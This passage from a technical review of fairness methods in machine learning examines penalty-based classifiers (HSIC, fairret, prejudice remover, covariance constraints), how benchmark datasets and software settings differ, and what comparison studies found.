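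They prove that for bell-shaped distributions $D_{CS}$ never exceeds the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, and call it a tighter bound. But this inequality means that a small KL divergence guarantees a small $D_{CS}$, not the reverse. It therefore gives no reason to expect better control of disparity, and the evidence for the new penalty has to come from the experiments.

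The table shows their results on Adult with sex as the sensitive attribute, averaged over ten runs of a neural network.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | True positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.856 | 0.165 | 0.08 |
| Gap | 0.824 | 0.013 | 0.20 |
| HSIC | 0.829 | 0.027 | 0.18 |
| Prejudice remover | 0.818 | 0.007 | 0.12 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 0.833 | 0.024 | 0.02 |

Every penalty nearly closes the gap in selection rates and lowers accuracy by two to four points. Three of them widen the gap in true positive rates. This is unsurprising, because far more men than women in Adult have high incomes, so equal selection rates tend to favour high-earning women over high-earning men. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty narrows both gaps. Narrowing both requires a model to wrongly accept a much larger share of women than of men. Liu and colleagues do not report false positive rates with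 these figures.

Shkabrii and colleagues apply HSIC to the features from which the network's last layer computes its scores. Their method, FairSplit, learns to divide these features into two sets. It lowers HSIC in the set it uses for prediction and raises HSIC in the set it discards, so that information about the group can move there. They prove an upper limit on the gap in mean scores, which grows with the square root of HSIC and of the number of features in use. Decisions can still differ between groups because the limit covers only mean scores.

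They compared each method at its fairest setting that kept at least 95% of the unpenalised model's average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. On Adult, HSIC on the predictions left a demographic parity gap of 0.019 and FairSplit left 0.010, with almost the same average precision. The difference was larger on a task using celebrity photographs, where the gap was 0.528 without a penalty, 0.239 with HSIC and 0.183 with FairSplit. A non-linear classifier could still recover the sensitive attribute from the features that FairSplit kept, so those features were not independent of it.

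### Distance to the nearest fair model

Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *FAIRRET*, built a PyTorch library of penalties in two forms. The violation form compares each group's rate $\gamma_k$, such as its mean probability, with the overall rate $\bar\gamma$:

$$v_k = \left|\frac{\gamma_k}{\bar\gamma} - 1\right|$$

For the eight applicants, $v$ is 0.306 for both groups. Dividing by the overall rate stops a model from lowering the penalty by shrinking all the probabilities together. The penalty is either the length of the vector of violations or a smooth version of the largest one, $\ln \sum_k e^{v_k} - \ln G$ for $G$ groups.

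The projection form measures how far the model's probabilities $p_i$ would have to move to become fair:

$$R = \min_f\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D(f_i \,\|\, p_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \gamma_k(f) = \bar\gamma \text{ for every group } k$$

Here $D$ is a distance between two probabilities. Buyl and colleagues offer the KL divergence, a symmetric relative of it and the squared difference.

With the KL divergence and demographic parity, the nearest fair model adds a separate constant to each group's scores. For the eight applicants, it lowers group A's scores by 0.81 and raises group B's by 0.81, so that both mean probabilities are 0.5. The KL divergence between the fair model and the original is 0.064 nats per person. No decision changes, because A2 and A3 still have scores of 0.19, and B2 and B3 still have scores of −0.19. The fair model has zero penalty even though it accepts three people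 from A and one from B. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that parity of probabilities only approximates parity of decisions, and suggest a steeper sigmoid if that becomes a problem.

At each training step, the library finds the nearest fair model, holds it fixed and moves the model being trained towards it. The KL version acts like a second log loss in which the fair probabilities replace the labels. For A2, the log loss pushes the score up with a gradient of size 0.269 and the penalty pushes it down with a gradient of size $(0.731 - 0.547)\lambda$, so the net push is downward once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.5. Ten optimisation steps were enough to find a good approximation of the nearest fair model.

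The library supports any parity notion whose rate is a ratio of two averages, each linear in the decisions. The table shows the main ones for the eight applicants' decisions.

| Parity notion | Rate compared | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | accepted | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Equal opportunity | accepted, among good payers | 1 | 1/2 |
| False positive parity | accepted, among defaulters | 1/2 | 0 |
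| Accuracy equality | correct decisions | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Predictive parity | good payers, among the accepted | 2/3 | 1 |
| False omission parity | good payers, among the rejected | 0 | 1/3 |
| Treatment equality | false negatives per false positive | 0 | undefined |

In the last three rows, the denominator depends on the model's decisions, which makes the constraint non-linear. Buyl and colleagues make it linear by fixing the target at the model's current overall rate and updating it during training. They have no proof that this converges.

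The library also accepts several sensitive attributes at once, including continuous ones such as age. It penalises each attribute separately, so it can miss disparities between combinations of attributes. Suppose the model gives people with both of two traits, or neither, a probability of 0.7, and people with exactly one a probability of 0.3. If the four combinations are equally common, the mean probability is 0.5 for people with and without each trait, and the penalty is zero.

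### The fairret experiments

Buyl and colleagues trained neural networks without sensitive attributes as inputs on four datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Task | Sensitive attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 41,108 | subscribes to a deposit | age, marital status |
| Credit card | 30,000 | defaults next month | sex, education, marital status, age |
| Law school | 65,535 | gains admission | race, sex |
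| ACSIncome | 195,665 | income above $50,000 | age, marital status, sex, race |

They compared their penalties with the prejudice remover, HSIC and an adversarial method, which trains a second network to guess the group and penalises the classifier if the guesses are accurate. They plotted the largest fairness violation against the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks cases. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, the KL projection had the best trade-off and the smooth maximum came second.

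That comparison favoured the new penalties, because the other implementations handle only one sensitive attribute while the plots showed violations over all of them. Buyl and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a single attribute per dataset. The KL projection again had the best trade-off for demographic parity, but the other methods were closer to it than before.

No method worked well for predictive parity or treatment equality. The KL projection usually worsened both the violation and the ranking. The smooth maximum never increased the violation, but reduced it much more reliably on the training data than on the test data.

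### Noise from small batches

All these penalties need group statistics, which gradient descent estimates from one batch at a time. Suppose a model's predicted probabilities have the same mean in both groups and a standard deviation of 0.25 within each. With equal numbers from each group, the two batch means will differ by about 0.07 on average in a batch of 32 and by about 0.01 in a batch of 1,024. The gap penalty therefore includes this sampling noise as well as any real disparity.

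The noise also biases training because it grows with the spread of the probabilities. A model can lower its average penalty by giving everyone similar probabilities, which reduces accuracy without improving parity.

Buyl and colleagues found that small batches overstated the penalty for an unfair model. With batches of about 1,024 records or more, the average penalty was close to its value on all 39,133 test records. They used batches of 4,096 in their experiments, while Han and colleagues used 4,096 for the largest datasets but only 32 for COMPAS and German credit. Even 1,024 can be too few if one group is rare. In Han and colleagues' version of Bank, a batch of that size contains about 27 members of the smaller group. They also found that fairness measures varied more than accuracy during training on tabular and image data, and small groups may be part of the reason. However, the computation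 needed for kernel penalties grows with the square of the batch size.

Another solution is to remove the bias by rewriting the squared gap $g^2$ as the maximum of $2wg - w^2$ over all $w$. For a fixed $w$, this expression is linear in $g$, so errors in different batches cancel out on average if the group sizes in the full data are known. Training can then adjust $w$ along with the model.

*A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) presents FERMI, an algorithm that provably converges even with small batches. With logistic regression on Adult, FERMI with batches of four nearly matched its own full-data results, while three rival penalties did not beat a naive baseline at a batch size of one. A successor, *Dr. FERMI* (2023), also kept its performance with batches of two and eight, while the other methods, except FERMI, got worse. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves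 that a penalty computed from a sample is biased, and obtains unbiased gradients by using batches of random size with a chosen minimum.

Bias from small batches is not always a serious problem in practice. *FairGrad* (2022) adjusts the weights of training examples according to the disparity in the current batch. Its linear models on CelebA were fair at every batch size tested, but the paper recommends larger batches because their results varied slightly less.

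### Changing the trade-off after training

Each penalty weight needs its own training run, which is a burden if the required level of parity changes after deployment. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) discusses an earlier remedy called YOTO, which gives a single network the penalty weight as an extra input. The user can change the weight at prediction time, but the network needs to be about twice as wide to match separately trained ones.

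Their own method combines training with group-specific thresholds. After the network has learned its features, a quick search finds the thresholds for any permitted gap. Allowing a larger gap reverses some of the decisions that the strictest thresholds had forced, and each reversal raises expected accuracy by $|2q - 1|$, where $q$ is the person's probability of a positive label. Decisions about people close to the strictest thresholds are reversed first and bring the largest gains. The training objective therefore moves scores towards those thresholds, while a log loss keeps the predictions accurate.

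Sakata and Fukuchi measured the trade-off by hypervolume, the area of the accuracy-disparity plot that a method's models cover, so higher is better. The last column shows the better score of two methods that need retraining for every setting.

| Dataset | Thresholds alone | YOTO | Sakata and Fukuchi | Best with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.726 | 0.607 | 0.820 | 0.773 |
| UTKFace | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.858 | 0.888 |
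| Adult | 0.785 | 0.649 | 0.801 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS | 0.760 | 0.644 | 0.816 | 0.841 |

The new method clearly beats YOTO, and its advantage over thresholds alone is largest on CelebA. On Adult, that advantage is only 0.016, well within the standard deviation of about 0.04 over five runs. The method is group-aware because it uses a person's group both to compute the score and to choose the threshold.

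## Datasets, software and settings behind the reported scores

Most of the experiments described so far include the Adult dataset, but their accuracies differ even before any fairness method is applied. Donini and colleagues started at 0.78, Bechavod and Ligett at 0.80, Lohaus and colleagues at about 0.81, Han and colleagues at 0.854 and Kamishima and colleagues, in their later study, at 0.862. This spread of eight percentage points is larger than the drop in accuracy that most of the penalties cause. Part of it comes from the choice of model, and the rest from choices that papers often mention only in passing, such as which records to keep, how to define the groups and how to tune the software.

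### The standard datasets

The table describes five common datasets as Han and colleagues prepared them. Constant accuracy is the accuracy of predicting the more common label for everyone. The last column gives the accuracy of a neural network without a fairness penalty.

| Dataset | Records | Positive label | Share positive | Sensitive attribute | Constant accuracy | Unconstrained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
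| Adult | 45,222 | income above $50,000 | 25% | sex or race | 75% | 85% |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | reoffends within two years | 45% | sex or race | 55% | 67% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | good credit risk | 70% | sex or age | 70% | 75% |
| Bank | 41,188 | subscribes to a term deposit | 11% | age | 89% | 91% |
| ACSIncome | 195,665 | income above $50,000 | 41% | sex or race | 59% | 82% |

A loss of two points of accuracy means little on ACSIncome, but on Bank it leaves a model hardly better than a constant prediction.

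The Adult dataset contains US census data from 1994. Its label records whether a person's income is above $50,000, an arbitrary cutoff near the 69th percentile of men's incomes but the 89th percentile of women's. A model that predicts a low income for every woman is correct for about 89% of women, so identifying the high earners among them would add little accuracy. With a lower cutoff, both the disparity between men and women and the accuracy lost by removing it could be quite different.

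COMPAS has no agreed set of features. Zafar and colleagues used five, while Han and colleagues' version has 405 columns after preprocessing. The extra columns don't seem to help, since accuracy without a fairness penalty is about 67% in both studies.

German Credit is small, and its information about sex is unreliable. One column records both sex and marital status. In the corrected codebook for its successor, South German Credit, single men share a code with women who are married, separated or divorced, so that code doesn't identify a person's sex. Studies that split German Credit by sex generally follow the older codebook, where that code covers only women.

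The Bank dataset comes from the telephone marketing campaigns of a Portuguese bank. One of its features is the length of the last call, which the bank learns only after the client has responded to the offer. Scores from models that use this feature overstate how well those models could choose whom to call.

Ding, Hardt, Miller and Schmidt built the folktables datasets in 2021 to replace Adult. They turned the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, into five prediction tasks: income (ACSIncome), employment, public health insurance, staying at the same address and travel time to work. Users choose the state and year, so a task's name alone does not identify the data. The 195,665 records above are for California in 2018.

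### One name, several versions

The Adult dataset is distributed as a training file of 32,561 records and a test file of 16,281. Researchers have used either file, both, or both without the records that have missing values. The number of records used from COMPAS varies even more, proportionally.

| Dataset | Study | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Kamishima and colleagues, 2012 | 16,281 |
| Adult | Berk and colleagues | 32,561 |
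| Adult | Zafar and colleagues; Han and colleagues | 45,222 |
| Adult | Agarwal and colleagues | 48,842 |
| COMPAS | Berk and colleagues | 3,373 |
| COMPAS | Zafar and colleagues | 5,278 |
| COMPAS | Han and colleagues | 6,172 |
| COMPAS | Agarwal and colleagues | 7,918 |

Versions of the same dataset differ in the people they include and the prediction task, as well as in size. Zafar and colleagues' COMPAS data include only black and white defendants. Dropping incomplete records can also change the measured disparity if one group has more missing values than the other. With the law school data, Agarwal and colleagues predicted who passes the bar exam, while Buyl and colleagues predicted who gains admission.

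The groups can differ too. Zafar and colleagues and Han and colleagues both used age as the sensitive attribute for Bank's 41,188 clients. But the smaller group has 1,978 members in the first study and about 1,070 in the second, so they must have drawn the age boundaries differently. Under the covariance constraint, the permitted gap in mean scores depends on the groups' shares of the data, so the same tolerance would allow a gap 1.8 times as large with the second set of groups.

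Han and colleagues compare accuracies from five earlier papers, which range from about 0.68 to 0.85 on Adult and from about 0.69 to 0.78 on German Credit. They attribute the spread to inconsistent data preparation and train-test splits. However, each paper introduced a different fairness method, and some of those methods give up accuracy for parity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data preparation. The lowest figures are also worse than always predicting the more common class, which gives an accuracy of 0.75 on Adult and 0.70 on German Credit.

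### An audit of the benchmark datasets

To check whether the usual datasets contain a disparity for fairness methods to remove, Han and colleagues trained an unconstrained model ten times on each, with different splits and random seeds. The table shows some of their results for demographic parity, with the standard deviation over the ten runs.

| Dataset, attribute | Gap, in points | p%-rule value | Advice |
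|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 33% | use |
| COMPAS, race | 16.8 ± 3.5 | 62% | use |
| ACS income, sex | 9.1 ± 0.3 | 79% | use |
| ACS travel time, sex | 8.6 ± 0.5 | 85% | use |
| Bank, age | 10.9 ± 4.3 | 44% | biased but unstable |
| German Credit, sex | 7.4 ± 4.4 | 90% | biased but unstable |
| ACS public insurance, sex | 2.1 ± 0.6 | 91% | drop |
| KDD Census, race | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 99% | drop |
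| ACS employment, sex | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 99% | drop |
| ACS same address, sex | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 100% | drop |

They also advise against using the employment, insurance and address tasks with race as the sensitive attribute. So three of the five tasks built to replace Adult are poor tests of demographic parity, at least in this version.

Results on German Credit are unstable because the dataset is small. A 30% test set contains about 93 people coded as women and 207 coded as men, so sampling error alone gives the gap a standard deviation of about five points, compared with about 0.6 points for a 30% test set from Adult. If a new method cuts the gap on German Credit from seven points to four in a single run, the difference could easily be due to chance. Even without a fairness penalty, the average p%-rule value on German Credit is above the usual target of 80%.

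*Themis-ml* (Bantilan, 2017) found similar uncertainty in the German Credit labels. The share of good credit risks was 7.5 percentage points lower for women than for men, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.6. For foreign workers, the gap was 20 points, with an interval from 5 to 35.

Han and colleagues note that their advice depends on the fairness measure. On the employment task, for example, the gap in selection rates between men and women is only 0.6 points, but the equalised-odds gap is 10.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Since the gap in true positive rates is 0.9 points, most of the disparity must be in false positives. Someone testing a penalty on selection rates could drop this dataset, but it would suit a test of a penalty on false positive rates.

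A small gap can also occur when a model makes almost the same decision for everyone. In the address task, 77% of people have a positive label and the model is right 77% of the time, so it accepts nearly everyone. It still ranks people clearly better than chance, and a disparity might appear at a higher threshold than the usual one.

On KDD Census, a larger relative of Adult, the p%-rule value depends heavily on which outcome is labelled 1. In Han and colleagues' version, 94% of people have label 1, which must therefore mean a low income. The p%-rule value for sex is 96%, which looks almost fair. The 3.6-point gap in selection rates implies that the model predicts a low income for about 99% of one group and 95% of the other. It therefore predicts a high income for about 1% and 5%, which gives a p%-rule value of only about 23%. The difference in selection rates is the same whichever outcome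 is labelled 1.

### The prejudice remover in software

Kamishima and colleagues wrote the original code for the prejudice remover in AIF360. The fairness-comparison study adapted it, and IBM modified the adapted version in 2018. AIF360 runs this code as a separate program. It writes the training data to a temporary text file, starts the script and reads the predictions back from another file.

The wrapper passes only the penalty weight $\eta$ to the script, so users cannot set the strength of the L2 penalty through it. It accepts only one sensitive attribute, which defaults to the first on the list, and reduces it to two groups. It removes all other declared sensitive attributes from the features. On a version of Adult that declares both sex and race, choosing sex as the sensitive attribute means the model trains without race, which could affect its accuracy.

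According to notes in the code, the original script also seems to drop every feature column after the sensitive attribute. AIF360 prevents this by putting the sensitive attribute last, but anyone who runs the script directly has to do the same.

The default weight is $\eta = 1$, although in the original Adult experiment even $\eta = 5$ left three quarters of the gap. The changes IBM lists concern unused files, a typing error and compatibility with newer versions of Python, so the penalty formula is probably the original one. If it is, the default has little effect, and a benchmark that keeps it would make the prejudice remover look ineffective.

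AIF360's version fits only logistic regression. Other software offers different models, different formulas or no prejudice remover at all:

| Software | Model | Setting | Scale of the penalty, as documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2012 | logistic regression per group | η from 5 to 30 | sum over records |
| AIF360 | logistic regression | η, default 1 | not stated |
| Holistic AI | logistic regression per group | η | sum over records |
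| themis-ml | logistic regression, described but apparently never released | none | normalised, from 0 to 1 |
| Fair Fairness Benchmark | neural network with two hidden layers | weights from 0.05 to 1 | not stated |
| Fairlearn | no prejudice remover | tolerance, default 0.01 | does not apply |

Bantilan's paper on themis-ml gives example code for a logistic regression with the prejudice remover but leaves the method out of its experiment. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the prejudice remover among the techniques that themis-ml implements, but neither themis-ml's reference manual nor its *Releases* list it. The project's owner archived themis-ml on GitHub in May 2023.

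Fairlearn offers the reductions method instead. A copy of its documentation on Tessl lists a default tolerance of 0.01, which allows a gap of up to two percentage points between groups on the training data. The method's `eta0` setting, which defaults to 2, is a learning rate and is unrelated to the prejudice remover's $\eta$.

### When the same η means different things

The 2012 objective sums both the log loss and the fairness penalty over all training records. Dividing both sums by the number of records $n$ doesn't change which weights are best, as long as $\lambda$ is also divided by $n$. Otherwise the L2 penalty becomes $n$ times as strong relative to the other terms. If a program averages one sum but not the other, the strength of the fairness penalty relative to the log loss changes by a factor of $n$.

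For the eight applicants, the log loss adds up to 4.13 and the penalty to 0.38, with averages of 0.516 and 0.048. At $\eta = 5$, the weighted penalty is 46% of the loss if both are sums or both are averages. If the program averages the loss but adds up the penalty, the weighted penalty is 3.7 times the loss, which corresponds to $\eta = 40$ in the original formula. If it adds up the loss but averages the penalty, $\eta = 5$ has the same effect as about 0.6 in the original formula. The factor of eight is the number of applicants, so on a large dataset it can be in the thousands.

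*Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, a page in the manual of Holistic AI, another fairness toolkit, gives both terms as sums, as the original paper does. But it uses "prejudice index" for both the mutual information per person (0.048 in the example) and its sum over all records (0.38), so a programmer following the page could implement either. Bantilan describes the penalty as normalised mutual information, which Kamishima and colleagues used to report results but not in training.

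Han and colleagues describe their version only in words, and their weights of 0.05 to 1 would have almost no effect in the original formula. Yet in their training curves for Adult, the demographic parity gap stays at about four points or less with the penalty, compared with 16.7 points without it. This suggests their code averages the log loss over each batch but sums the penalty. With batches of 1,024 records, a weight of 0.05 would then act like a weight of about 51 in the original formula. Whatever the reason, weights from their benchmark should not be used to choose the setting in AIF360.

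The initial weights can also affect the result, because the objective isn't convex. Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.mitigation.PrejudiceRemover* can start from zeros, random numbers, a logistic regression fitted to everyone, or a separate one fitted to each group, as in the original method.

### What the documentation leaves out

In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) examined the online documentation of 20 methods from five fairness toolkits, including AIF360 and Fairlearn. They looked for basic facts such as which models a method works with, which groups it can handle and which fairness notion it enforces.

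AIF360's documentation does not give the fairness notion for three of its 13 methods, including the prejudice remover. It also does not make clear which kinds of groups the prejudice remover supports, and only an expert could deduce which models are compatible with it. Nor does it make clear whether 11 of the 13 methods can handle more than two groups.

Some descriptions of the method are misleading. PIKA Lab's *Prejudice Remover* presents it as a remedy for both direct and indirect discrimination, although the method targets only indirect prejudice. Han and colleagues write that it minimises the mutual information between "prediction accuracy" and the sensitive attribute. Taken literally, this would equalise the groups' accuracies, not their selection rates.

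Defrance and colleagues propose a standard information sheet for each implementation, tied to a particular software version, and have published 24 of them. Each sheet has labelled fields for the fairness notion, the compatible models and the datasets on which developers have tested the method. It has no field for default settings or the scale of a penalty, so readers can't tell what $\eta = 1$ means unless authors add these details in the free text.

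### Choosing the penalty weight

Weights don't carry over between programs or datasets, so each combination of program and dataset needs its own range. A sensible search runs from a weight so small that the gap barely changes to one so large that the model gives everyone the same prediction. Values that grow by a roughly constant factor, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, cover this range with few training runs. Han and colleagues tried 15 weights for the prejudice remover on each of 19 combinations of tabular dataset and sensitive attribute. They ran each setting ten times, for 2,850 runs in total, and published the logs.

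The choice among the resulting models should depend on validation data, a part of the dataset kept out of both training and the final test. In an exercise from Université Paris-Saclay, students choose a threshold for the prejudice remover and may not base any decision on the test data. Han and colleagues split their data only into training and test sets. This is fine for plotting the results of every weight, but a reader who picks the best point on such a plot is tuning on the test set.

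Choosing the model with the smallest measured gap can produce a large error. Suppose 15 penalty weights have no effect on German Credit, so every model's gap averages 7.4 points across random splits, with a standard deviation of 4.4. If one measures each model once, on a different random split, the smallest of the 15 gaps will be close to zero on average. Reporting that model would make a useless penalty appear to have removed the disparity. The effect is weaker if all the models share one test set, because their sampling errors are then similar.

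Comparing models also requires a rule for weighing accuracy against parity, which Bantilan lists as an open question. A simple option is to subtract the parity gap from the accuracy, but this can favour useless models. In the 2012 experiment on Adult, the prejudice remover scores 0.751 by this rule at $\eta = 15$ and 0.759 at $\eta = 30$, both below the 0.76 for predicting a low income for everyone. Bechavod and Ligett's rule, which adds the error rate to the gaps in error rates, has the same weakness.

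A better approach is to fix the largest acceptable gap and choose the most accurate model within it. Amazon Science's *AWS releases code to help reduce bias in machine learning models* describes a library that tunes a model's ordinary settings this way, and reports that such tuning can reduce bias by itself. A limit of 0.05 on the 2012 results would give $\eta = 15$. Because the gap on validation data is an estimate, a model that just meets the limit there will often exceed it on new data. A stricter limit during tuning reduces that risk.

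The answer can also depend on how one tunes the model's other settings, as the comparison of SearchFair with the covariance constraint showed. For a fair comparison, every method needs the same tuning rule and a similar number of training runs.

### Thresholds, stopping and reporting

A fairness penalty can shift everyone's predicted probability, making the usual threshold of 0.5 unsuitable. This probably explains why the original prejudice remover selected so few people in the 2017 experiment on Adult. If the threshold is tuned, it should be chosen on validation data together with the penalty weight, and the unconstrained model's threshold should be tuned on the same data. Otherwise, part of the measured difference between the models comes from the threshold.

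The threshold also affects the fairness measures. For the eight applicants, raising it from 0 to 1.5 cuts the demographic parity gap from 0.5 to 0.25, but it also leaves only A1 with a loan and lowers the p%-rule value from 33% to zero. Reporting only the gap would make the higher threshold look fairer, so readers also need each group's selection rate.

Neural networks also need a rule for when to stop training. Fairness measures fluctuate more than accuracy, so stopping at the step with the smallest gap favours chance results. Han and colleagues instead stop when the learning rate falls below a fixed value, which doesn't depend on the results. However, they describe the learning rate schedule in two ways. In one passage, the rate starts at 0.001 and halves every 50 steps, so it would take 350 steps to fall below the limit of 0.00001. In another, it starts at 0.01 and is divided by ten every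 50 steps, so it reaches the limit at step 150. Only the second schedule fits the 150 training steps they report.

To make a result comparable, a paper should state the number of records, the features, the definition of the groups and which label counts as positive. It should also give the penalty formula with its scale, the weights tried, the rule for choosing among them, the threshold and the software version. Reporting the accuracy of a constant prediction and of an unconstrained model on the same splits helps readers judge how much accuracy is lost to fairness. If all methods use the same splits, readers can also compare them split by split, which removes much of the random variation that makes German Credit results so hard to interpret.

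## What the comparison studies found

Researchers prepare data and tune competing methods differently from paper to paper, so published scores can't show which method is better. Since 2018, several research groups have therefore each tested many fairness methods under a single set-up. Their results for the penalised logistic learners conflict, partly because most of the studies left out the prejudice remover, the covariance constraint or the reductions method.

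### Four approaches and random splits

In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) compared variations of four approaches on five datasets. The four included the prejudice remover and the covariance constraint but not the reductions method. Each algorithm tended to do well on particular measures of fairness, although many of the measures were strongly correlated.

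Friedler and colleagues found that the scores of fairness methods changed noticeably when they varied how the data was split into training and test sets, and they concluded that such methods may be "more brittle than previously thought". Later studies cite this result more than any other.

Some of this variation comes from small datasets. One of the five contains the 118 firefighters from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, so a test set with a third of them has 39 people. If 16 of those belong to the smaller group and about half of each group is selected, the demographic parity gap has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. On a 30% test set from Adult, the standard error is about 0.6 points. The split also changes the model, since a penalty estimated from 79 training records can shift when a few people move between the training and test sets.

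### Covariance constraints against reductions

*Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms* (2020), by Jones, Hickey and colleagues at the credit bureau Experian, compares 28 combinations of model and fairness method. They chose methods that a practitioner could use easily, requiring open-source code, good documentation, a continuous score as output and a single setting for the strength of the fairness correction. The combinations included both versions of the covariance constraint, and the reductions method with logistic regression and with boosted trees, but not the prejudice remover or any postprocessing.

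The experiments used three real and four synthetic datasets, and ran Adult twice, once with sex and once with race as the sensitive attribute. In the synthetic data, the group affects the label either directly or through other features, and in two of the datasets this happens only for some combinations of features. Each dataset had three to five random splits.

Jones and colleagues turned scores into decisions using either the usual threshold of 0.5 or a threshold chosen to select 20% of people, as a lender with a fixed budget might. The table shows the most accurate model with a p%-rule value above 80%, followed by its accuracy and its p%-rule value as a fraction.

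| Dataset | Threshold of 0.5 | About 20% selected |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | reweighted boosted trees, 0.76 / 0.87 | penalised neural network, 0.57 / 0.80 |
| Titanic survival | covariance, loss budget, 0.65 / 0.81 | reweighted logistic regression, 0.53 / 0.81 |
| Adult, sex | penalised neural network, 0.84 / 0.81 | covariance, loss budget, 0.82 / 0.92 |
| Adult, race | covariance, loss budget, 0.84 / 0.91 | covariance, loss budget, 0.82 / 0.95 |
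| Synthetic, direct effect | reductions, logistic regression, 0.87 / 0.99 | covariance, loss budget, 0.76 / 0.97 |
| Synthetic, effect through other features | covariance limit, 0.65 / 0.81 | covariance, loss budget, 0.61 / 0.91 |
| Synthetic, direct effect with interactions | covariance limit, 0.66 / 0.81 | covariance, loss budget, 0.59 / 0.91 |
| Synthetic, other features with interactions | reweighted boosted trees, 0.70 / 0.81 | penalised neural network, 0.60 / 0.89 |

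The covariance constraint produced the best model in nine of the 16 comparisons. The version that minimises covariance within a loss budget was best in seven of these, and the version that caps covariance at 0.05 was best in the other two. The reductions method produced the best model in one comparison.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because Jones and colleagues picked the winners by test results and reported each winner's scores from the split on which it was most accurate. A model can also meet the 80% rule without being useful. On the Titanic data, where 37% of passengers survived, predicting death for everyone is 63% accurate. The winner at a threshold of 0.5 is two percentage points more accurate than that, and the winner with a fixed selection rate is ten points less accurate.

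The reductions method did poorly partly because of how Jones and colleagues varied its strength. They gave every method a strength $\lambda$ from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction) and set the tolerance of the reductions method to $1 - \lambda$. On Adult, an unconstrained model selects women at a rate only about 0.11 below the overall rate, so any tolerance above 0.11 changes nothing. Nearly nine tenths of the range of $\lambda$ therefore had no effect, which fits their observation that fairness peaked within a narrow part of it.

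This hurts the method in their summary measure, which they call fair efficiency:

$$\Theta = \frac{2K_pK_f}{K_p + K_f}$$

$K_p$ measures how well the model ranks people, averaged over all values of $\lambda$, and $K_f$ is a fairness measure averaged over all values of $\lambda$ and all thresholds. Because of this averaging, a method can score better just because its $\lambda$ happens to be on a convenient scale. $K_f$ also gives thresholds that accept almost everyone as much weight as those a lender would use, even though any model has a p%-rule value near 100% when it accepts almost everyone.

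On every dataset except Titanic, the reductions method also failed to reach the 20% selection rate, probably because it scores each person by the share of models in a lottery that accept them. When the lottery has few models, the score takes few distinct values, and there may be no threshold that selects close to 20% of people.

Some fair models were also slow to fit. The loss-budget version of the covariance constraint sometimes got stuck and took more than 100 seconds, and the reductions method with boosted trees took at least 50 seconds on average. The best-calibrated models were always unconstrained. Jones and colleagues measured calibration by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between probability and label, so lower is better. On Adult and Titanic, the worst fair model scored more than 0.41 above the best model. Giving everyone a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25, so the worst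 models must have given many people a high probability of the wrong label.

### Profit instead of accuracy

Accuracy gives the same weight to a defaulted loan and a refused good payer, but a lender usually loses far more on the default. If each repaid loan earns 10 and each default costs 60, the original model for the eight applicants, which approves A1, A2, A3 and B1, loses 30. A model that approves only A1 and B1 has the same accuracy of 75% and a demographic parity gap of zero, and makes a profit of 20. Parity and profit improve together here because the stricter model avoids the one defaulter.

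*Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2022) used profit to compare fairness methods on credit data. The prejudice remover was one of the training-time methods, which as a class balanced profit and fairness well. Lenders could reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at a relatively low cost. Kozodoi and colleagues recommend separation, the counterpart of equalised odds, as the fairness criterion for credit scores, because lenders have a legitimate interest in telling good payers from bad ones.

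### Eighteen variants on three datasets

Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022), in *Through the Data Management Lens*, tested 18 variants of 13 methods on Adult, COMPAS and German credit, with logistic regression as the unconstrained model. They left out the prejudice remover, calling it "empirically inferior" without giving numbers, although Zafar and colleagues had found in 2017 that it performed about as well as the covariance constraint. The reductions method appears only in the appendix because the main comparison already included a similar method, the meta-algorithm by Celis and colleagues.

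The table gives averages over five-fold cross-validation. The p%-rule is again given as a fraction, and the last column for each dataset shows the gap in true positive rates. On COMPAS, the positive prediction is that a person will not reoffend.

| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult p%-rule | Adult gap | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS p%-rule | COMPAS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
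| Covariance near zero | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Covariance, loss budget | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Covariance of errors | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Reductions, demographic parity | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Reductions, equalised odds | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

On COMPAS, the strict covariance constraint reached parity by predicting "will not reoffend" for about 94% of people, as its precision of 0.55 and recall of 0.94 imply. Its accuracy was 0.55, no better than that of a constant prediction.

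On Adult, its accuracy also equals that of predicting a low income for everyone, but it selects about a quarter of people and finds 56% of the high earners.

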